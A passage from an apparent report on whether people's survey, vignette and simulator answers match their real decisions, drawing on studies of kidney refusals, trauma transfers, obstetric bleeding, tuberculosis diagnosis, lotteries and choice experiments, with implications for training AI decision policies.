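The person who made the decision can often supply information missing from the log. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an investing assistant ask its user how satisfied they were with a trade, or which of two trades was better. After declining a kidney, a surgeon could record on a form whether she was able to accept it, which patients she considered, how likely she thought it was to fail, and whether she would decline it again.

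Marlais and colleagues show that busy hospitals can record why they refuse an organ. In 2011 and 2014, UK centres that declined a kidney for a child received a short form that listed possible reasons, including a lack of staff or theatre time, and left space for comments. All ten centres returned every form, covering 101 refusals. They cited the donor's health or cause of death for 75% of refusals and a lack of staff for 3%. The 3% is far higher than the 0.07% for unavailable teams and facilities in the US codes, but it represents only about three refusals, and the UK centres could give several reasons for each.

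Existing notes may help explain a decision when it is too late to ask about it. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) infers the aims of treatment from clinical notes instead of from actions alone. In *An Analysis of Free-Text Refusals as an Indicator of Readiness*, Ge, Ku and colleagues (2022) searched the comments attached to a general refusal code for US liver offers. They identified 677 patients who had missed an offer because of logistical problems on the patient's side, and suspected that patients from ethnic minorities face more of these problems. If so, a model that treated the refusals as preferences could learn to offer those patients fewer livers.

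Follow-up answers are self-reports, so they can be inaccurate, and a surgeon who fears blame may not admit a mistake. Questions about plain facts, such as whether a theatre was free, are more reliable than questions about motives. The developer should also ask about a random sample of decisions, since asking only about surprising ones would distort estimates of how often each reason applies. The sample can be small. In the theatre example, the surgeon declined 64 kidneys from 65-year-old donors, 60 of them because no theatre was free. If the developer asked about 16 of the 64 at random, the surgeon would give that reason for about 15.

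## Do the answers match what people do?

A hospital that logs its doctors' decisions can check those doctors' survey answers and simulator decisions against the log. Researchers seldom do this. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 30 studies that inferred clinicians' priorities from their answers to written cases. Only six compared the answers with any outside reference, such as a guideline, and only two of those used data on actual patients.

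### Emergency physicians in a simulator and at work

Mohan and colleagues built a trauma simulator in which emergency physicians at a hospital without a trauma centre decide whether to transfer injured patients to a hospital that has one. The physicians worked a 45-minute online shift with up to 13 severely injured patients, 13 with minor injuries and 10 with other complaints. Vital signs changed every ten seconds, and severely injured patients died if nobody treated them. The researchers then obtained records of injured patients the same physicians had treated since 2021, and analysed both sets of decisions in the same way.

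They used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for a wrong decision. A physician may be unable to tell a severe injury from a minor one, or may tell them apart well but prefer to err on one side when unsure. The theory treats each patient's apparent severity as a point on a line. Severe cases tend to lie further along the line than minor ones, but the two groups overlap, and the physician transfers everyone beyond a certain point. The distance between the groups measures diagnostic skill, $d'$. The position of the cut-off is the decisional threshold, $c$, which Mohan and colleagues interpret as the physician's preference between the two kinds of error:

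$$d' = \ln\frac{H}{M} - \ln\frac{F}{R}, \qquad c = \ln\frac{R}{F}$$

$H$ is the share of severely injured patients the physician transfers and $M$ is the share she keeps. $F$ and $R$ are the same two shares for patients with minor injuries. In the simulator, physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries, so

$$d' = \ln\frac{0.84}{0.16} - \ln\frac{0.37}{0.63} \approx 1.66 + 0.53 = 2.19, \qquad c = \ln\frac{0.63}{0.37} \approx 0.53$$

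The median physician scored 1.9 for skill and 0.47 for the threshold, close to these pooled figures.

Mohan and colleagues define positive values of the threshold $c$ as reluctance to transfer, yet describe a value of 0.47 as a tendency to transfer too many patients. The formula uses only the patients with minor injuries, so a positive value means only that the physician transfers fewer than half of them. The error rates are easier to interpret. In the simulator, physicians transferred 37% of minor cases unnecessarily and kept 16% of severe ones. The threshold also depends on skill as well as preference. A physician who gets better at recognising minor injuries will transfer fewer of those patients, which raises $c$ even if she weighs the two errors as before.

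Of 180 physicians invited, 45 used the simulator, and 38 of those had records for comparison. Across all 38, skill in the simulator was not correlated with skill in practice. The correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.76) among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, and −0.26 (95% CI −0.87 to 0.50) among the rest. Across all 38, the correlation between thresholds in the simulator and in practice was 0.22 (95% CI −0.12 to 0.51, p = 0.18).

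This is some evidence that diagnostic skill carries over for physicians who see many severe injuries. It is much weaker evidence that preferences don't carry over, because the interval for the threshold includes 0.46, the same correlation that was taken as evidence for skill. The researchers had wanted 64 participants. Measurement error also makes a real correlation harder to detect. If the true correlation were 0.5 and each measure had a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation would be 0.35, and a study of 38 people would detect it little more than half the time.

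The simulator also provided little data on each physician's threshold. Participants completed 20 trauma cases on average, so a typical physician judged about ten minor injuries. A physician who transferred three of the ten would get a threshold of 0.85, and one who transferred four would get 0.41. A single decision therefore makes a large difference to a physician's rank.

### A much larger difference in transfer rates

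The physicians transferred a much smaller share of patients at work than in the simulator. In a typical year, the median physician saw 9 severely injured patients and transferred 2 (22%), and saw 579 with minor injuries and transferred 15 (about 3%). In the simulator, the rates were 84% and 37%. Median skill was similar in the two settings, at 2.44 in practice, but the median threshold was 0.47 in the simulator and 3.38 in practice. In the terms used for driving simulators, the threshold lacked absolute validity, and the study couldn't show relative validity.

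Part of the difference could arise even if the physicians' values are the same in both settings. Half of the simulator's trauma patients had severe injuries, compared with about 1 in 65 injured patients in practice. Suppose a sign is eight times as common in severe injuries as in minor ones. A patient with that sign has an 89% chance of a severe injury in the simulator but only an 11% chance in the emergency department, because minor injuries are so much more common there. A physician who weighs the two errors the same way in both settings might therefore transfer the simulated patient and keep the real one.

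Transferring someone also took less effort in the simulator. Mohan and colleagues had cut the number of available tests and treatments from 250 in an earlier version to 25 so that physicians would answer faster. They suspect that the reduced effort distorted the results, yet almost all of the 12 physicians they interviewed called the simulation realistic. A developer therefore can't take participants' sense of realism as evidence that their preferences will carry over to practice.

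A better simulator study would use the proportion of severe injuries found in practice, or tell physicians what proportion to expect. It would also include many more minor cases. Both changes would take a lot of physicians' time, because at 1 severe case in 65, a physician would have to judge hundreds of patients before anyone could estimate her skill.

### Written cases and documented care

Answers to written cases matched practice much more closely in a French study of severe bleeding after childbirth. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015) turned patient files from seven maternity units into vignettes that unfolded in steps. At each step, the obstetrician read how the woman was doing and chose treatments from a list, and could not change earlier answers. Each of the 30 obstetricians received four vignettes, two based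 on patients they had treated themselves at least a year earlier, with identifying details changed, and two based on colleagues' patients.

The obstetricians' final choice of treatment matched the documented one in 49 of 60 cases (82%) for their own former patients and in 29 of 60 (48%) for colleagues' patients. This contrast makes the study persuasive, because if the facts of a case had dictated the treatment, the obstetricians would have matched the records about equally well for both groups.

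Memory is an obvious alternative explanation, so the researchers asked participants to pick out the two vignettes closest to cases they had managed. One obstetrician picked both correctly, 26 picked one, two picked neither, and one claimed all four. Excluding the last, they averaged 0.97 correct picks, close to the 1 expected from guessing. A case they didn't consciously recognise might still have influenced their answers, but the results give no sign of it.

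The match may reflect hospital policies as much as obstetricians' own preferences. Maternity units differ in their policies for this kind of bleeding, so a doctor may have chosen her unit's usual treatment in both the vignette and the delivery room. A developer could use her answers to train an AI policy that reproduces her practice very well and still learn little about which treatment she would prefer if she worked elsewhere.

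Rousseau and colleagues also compared the order of treatments, which matched in 72% of the obstetricians' own cases. In five of the 17 mismatches, the obstetrician had removed the woman's uterus immediately but tried other treatments first on paper. In another five, the obstetrician chose on paper to compress the uterus from inside with a balloon or packing, which had become common in France only after the original deliveries, so these mismatches probably reflect a change in practice rather than a mistaken answer.

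The study included only women who had received a major treatment, such as a transfusion or surgery, or been transferred to intensive care. It therefore couldn't show whether obstetricians sometimes do too little for a patient they would treat promptly in a written case.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Other researchers have looked for that failure by sending standardised patients to clinics. These are actors trained to present the same symptoms to every doctor, usually without the doctor knowing that the visit is a test. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes how researchers later give the same doctors a written or spoken case with identical symptoms. The difference between how a doctor responds to the actor and to the case is called the "know-do gap".

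The gap between what people say they would do and what they do can be very large. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81% of cases correctly in vignettes, 45 percentage points more than with actors posing as patients. The patient had symptoms that should make a doctor suspect tuberculosis, and correct management meant ordering a chest X-ray or sputum test, or referring the patient. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that doctors in Delhi ordered one of those tests 62 percentage points more often in vignettes than in visits from actors. In both countries, doctors also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they said they would.

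Data on individuals in *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* suggest that the gap varies between doctors, so a developer may not be able to use vignettes even to rank doctors or compare their priorities. Of 104 rural providers in south-western China who completed both a vignette and a visit from an actor, 56 prescribed something in the vignette and 70 did so in the visit. Only 54% (also 56 providers) made the same decision both times, and at those prescribing rates 51% would have done so if the two decisions were unrelated. A provider's vignette answer therefore predicted almost nothing about that provider's decision in the visit.

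One study found a close match, but under different conditions. In *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012) observed 20 private practitioners in Myanmar examining a real child with a fever. One to five days later, the same practitioners examined a life-size doll while an actor played the mother. Average scores were 46.8 out of 61 with the real child and 45.5 with the doll. The main difference was that practitioners asked the real mothers more about malaria medicines the child had already taken.

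An observer was in the room both times in Myanmar, whereas the doctors in the tuberculosis studies thought nobody was checking. This could explain why the Myanmar scores matched, since people may follow the rules in front of an observer whether the patient is a child or a doll, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Individual practitioners' scores also matched less closely than the averages. For questions about the child's symptoms, the averages were 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, but practitioners' two scores agreed no better than chance.

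### Real and hypothetical money

Economists can better isolate the effect of stakes by paying out on some answers and leaving others hypothetical. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, offered students and business school staff ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. At the lowest stakes, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery was 10% in the first pair and rose by 10 percentage points with each pair. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safer lottery in the first four pairs and then switch, so each further safe choice shows more caution.

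Participants then faced the same ten choices with prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large. When the money was real, the researchers drew one of the ten choices at random and paid out on it, so a participant offered the largest prizes could win up to $346.50.

| Size of prizes | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 5.2 | Not tested |
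| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People became more cautious as real prizes grew, but hardly changed their answers as hypothetical prizes grew. When prizes were 20 times the lowest level, 62% of people made at least six safe choices for real money, compared with 40% for hypothetical money. The share was also 40% for real prizes of a few dollars.

Harrison and colleagues pointed out that participants always made the choices with large real prizes after those with small ones, so the order could have contributed to the effect. In their own experiment, when prizes were ten times the lowest level, people made 6.4 safe choices on average if they had done the small-prize choices first, and 6.0 if they hadn't. In a second paper, Holt and Laury (2005) removed the problem by giving each person only one set of choices. Average safe choices rose from 5.7 to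 6.7 when real prizes were 20 times as large, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when the prizes were hypothetical.

A difference of one safe choice can involve a meaningful amount of money. At this level, someone who makes six safe choices gives up about $10 in average winnings to avoid the risk on the sixth pair but won't give up $17 on the seventh, while someone who makes seven will.

For high-stakes systems, the most worrying result is that real and hypothetical choices were almost identical when prizes were small (5.7 and 5.6). A developer who checked a questionnaire against small real payments would wrongly conclude that hypothetical answers were also accurate for large ones. Later experiments have not always found that paying people changes their answers, so the effect probably depends on both the task and the stakes.

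Clatterbuck and colleagues, who cite these results, add that lottery questions would be even less valid in an AI product than in a laboratory, because economists usually pay participants based on one of their choices and a product's setup screen wouldn't. They suggest asking about decisions the agent will face, such as a choice between a flight connection that could take 14 or 16 hours and one that could take 8 or 20. Such questions are more realistic, but users still answer them without experiencing the outcome. A developer could instead let users correct the agent's first few real bookings and learn from those corrections.

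### Choice experiments and later behaviour

Health researchers have tested choice experiments by using the fitted weights to predict whether each respondent will accept something, such as a vaccine or a screening test, and then checking whether the person did. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined six such studies and found that the predictions were correct for 88% of the people who accepted but only 34% of those who declined. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies, including later ones, and found 89% and 52%.

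Suppose 60 of 100 people will accept a screening test. At Zhang and colleagues' rates, an experiment would correctly predict acceptance for about 53 of them and wrongly predict it for 19 of the 40 who will decline, for a total of 72 instead of 60. Experiments may overpredict acceptance because saying yes to a hypothetical test takes no time and causes no discomfort.

High accuracy can also be misleading when nearly everyone makes the same choice. In a Dutch study of bowel cancer screening by Huls and de Bekker-Grob, the model was right about 513 of 568 people (90%). But 520 people had the screening, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. The model identified only 3 of the 48 who declined. Always predicting the more common choice would also have beaten the model in half of the 12 comparisons for which Zhang and colleagues give figures. A forecaster may not know in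 advance which choice will be more common, but these results are weak evidence that the experiments captured what distinguishes one person from another.

Some models did far better. In another Dutch study, by de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, the model correctly predicted 94% of decisions about influenza vaccination; 63% of people had the vaccine. People make this decision every year, so many respondents probably knew from experience what they would do. Zhang and colleagues caution that a single team produced the strongest results. The other teams' experiments identified 85% of people who accepted and 39% of those who declined.

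Accepting a vaccine is also a different kind of decision from choosing between kidney patients, which requires trading off some patient features against others. None of the 14 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review tested whether people make the same trade-offs in real choices as they do in experiments.

The closest evidence comes from studies of choices between several real options. *Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?* reports a comparison of Dutch breast cancer patients' answers in a choice experiment about hospitals with the same patients' insurance claims. The model predicted that 58.5% would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 21.7% did, and most went to hospitals nearby. For cataract surgery, the model predicted that 53.6% would choose a high-quality hospital, and 34.4% did. The paper notes that the claims didn't show which hospitals had been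 recommended to patients. If family doctors usually recommended the nearest hospital, patients may have cared about quality as much as they said but followed their doctors' advice.

A Welsh study is closer to the decisions a high-stakes AI system would make, because the respondents were deciding for other people. Linley and Hughes surveyed 41 people involved in appraising new medicines for Wales. The experiment varied the number of patients, the health gained per patient and the cost of that gain. Models fitted to the answers matched 64% of the real decisions on medicines. That is not much better than a coin toss for a two-way decision, though real appraisals also involve evidence and argument that these three factors don't capture.

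Quaife and colleagues warn that researchers often follow up only some of an experiment's respondents. If people who accept a service are easier to trace than people who decline it, the model will seem to predict behaviour better than it does. Answering the survey can also change people's behaviour. In a study of chlamydia screening, people answered the questions shortly before a doctor offered them the test, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the questions may have prepared them for that decision.

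### Is the answer wrong, or the conduct?

A developer who finds that people's answers don't match their behavior has to choose which to train on. A sound medical standard, where one exists, can settle the choice. The doctors in the tuberculosis studies knew and said that a patient with those symptoms needed a test. A policy trained on their visits would learn to skip the test and hand out unnecessary medicines, so their answers make better labels than their behavior.

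That reasoning assumes the doctors could have followed their own advice. In the asthma study, a shortage of medicines explained very little. Of all the providers who answered the vignette, 54% would have prescribed something, and 51% would have done so with the medicines they had. A developer would also need to check whether X-ray machines and laboratories were available before blaming the doctors.

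For lotteries, people's actual choices are better evidence of their preferences than their hypothetical answers. The experimenters told participants the exact prizes and chances, so nobody lacked information or equipment. The most likely explanation is that people underestimated how cautious they would be with large sums. An investing assistant trained on their hypothetical answers would take risks that its users would refuse when choosing for themselves.

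The obstetricians who delayed surgery in their written answers are harder to judge. Rousseau and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a text can't convey the urgency of a real haemorrhage, so the obstetricians may have seen at the bedside that waiting was too dangerous. If so, their conduct reflects better information and should count for more than their answers. The second is that they may have known that guidelines treat removal of the uterus as a last resort, and wanted to look good. If so, the records show more accurately what they do, but their answers may still be a better guide to what a policy should do.

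Neither the simulator nor the records would give good labels for trauma triage. Guidelines call for transferring severely injured patients, and physicians came much closer to doing so in the simulator than in the records. But a policy that copied the simulator's rates would transfer about 214 patients with minor injuries per physician each year, instead of 15. A policy trained on the records would fail to transfer most severely injured patients. A developer would do better to estimate each patient's chance of a severe injury from outcomes, and ask physicians directly how many unnecessary transfers they would accept to avoid missing one severe injury.

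Sometimes people's answers differ from the record of what they did because the record is wrong. *Vignette Research Methodology* (Payton and Gould, 2022) describes research by Peabody and colleagues that used visits by actors posing as patients as the benchmark for quality of care. Vignettes came closer to that benchmark than patients' charts did.

When a surgeon's survey answers about kidney patients conflict with her past decisions, no medical standard can settle which to trust, so the developer has to ask her what happened. If she says that no operating theatre was free that night, the record is probably a poor guide to her preferences. If she says that she hadn't pictured the family when she answered the survey, her answer is probably the poor guide. If she says that she gave in to pressure from a colleague, the mismatch suggests that she acted badly.

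In DARPA's triage programme, people's answers predicted some of their behaviour in virtual reality, but no real patient's life depended on their decisions. The table therefore covers only comparisons with real choices, or with visits that doctors believed were real.

| Source | Comparison | What matched | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | Simulated triage and the same physicians' patient records | Diagnostic skill, among physicians who saw more severe injuries (correlation 0.46) | Transfer rates. The correlation between thresholds was 0.22, too uncertain to rule out a match |
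| Rousseau and colleagues | Written cases and documented care for severe bleeding | Final treatment in 82% of the obstetricians' own cases | The order of treatment in 28% of those cases |
| *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* | Vignettes and unannounced visits by actors | Little: correct management was far less common in visits | 81% correct in vignettes, 45 points fewer in visits |
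| *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* | Vignettes and visits by actors | The decision to prescribe in 54% of cases, about the rate expected by chance | Which providers prescribed |
| Aung and colleagues | Acted cases and real patients, both under observation | Average scores for most tasks | Questions about earlier malaria medicines |
| Holt and Laury | Hypothetical and real lotteries | Caution with small prizes | Caution with prizes 20 times as large |
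| Zhang and colleagues | Choice experiments and later health choices | 89% of people who accepted a service | About half of people who declined, and the choice of hospital |
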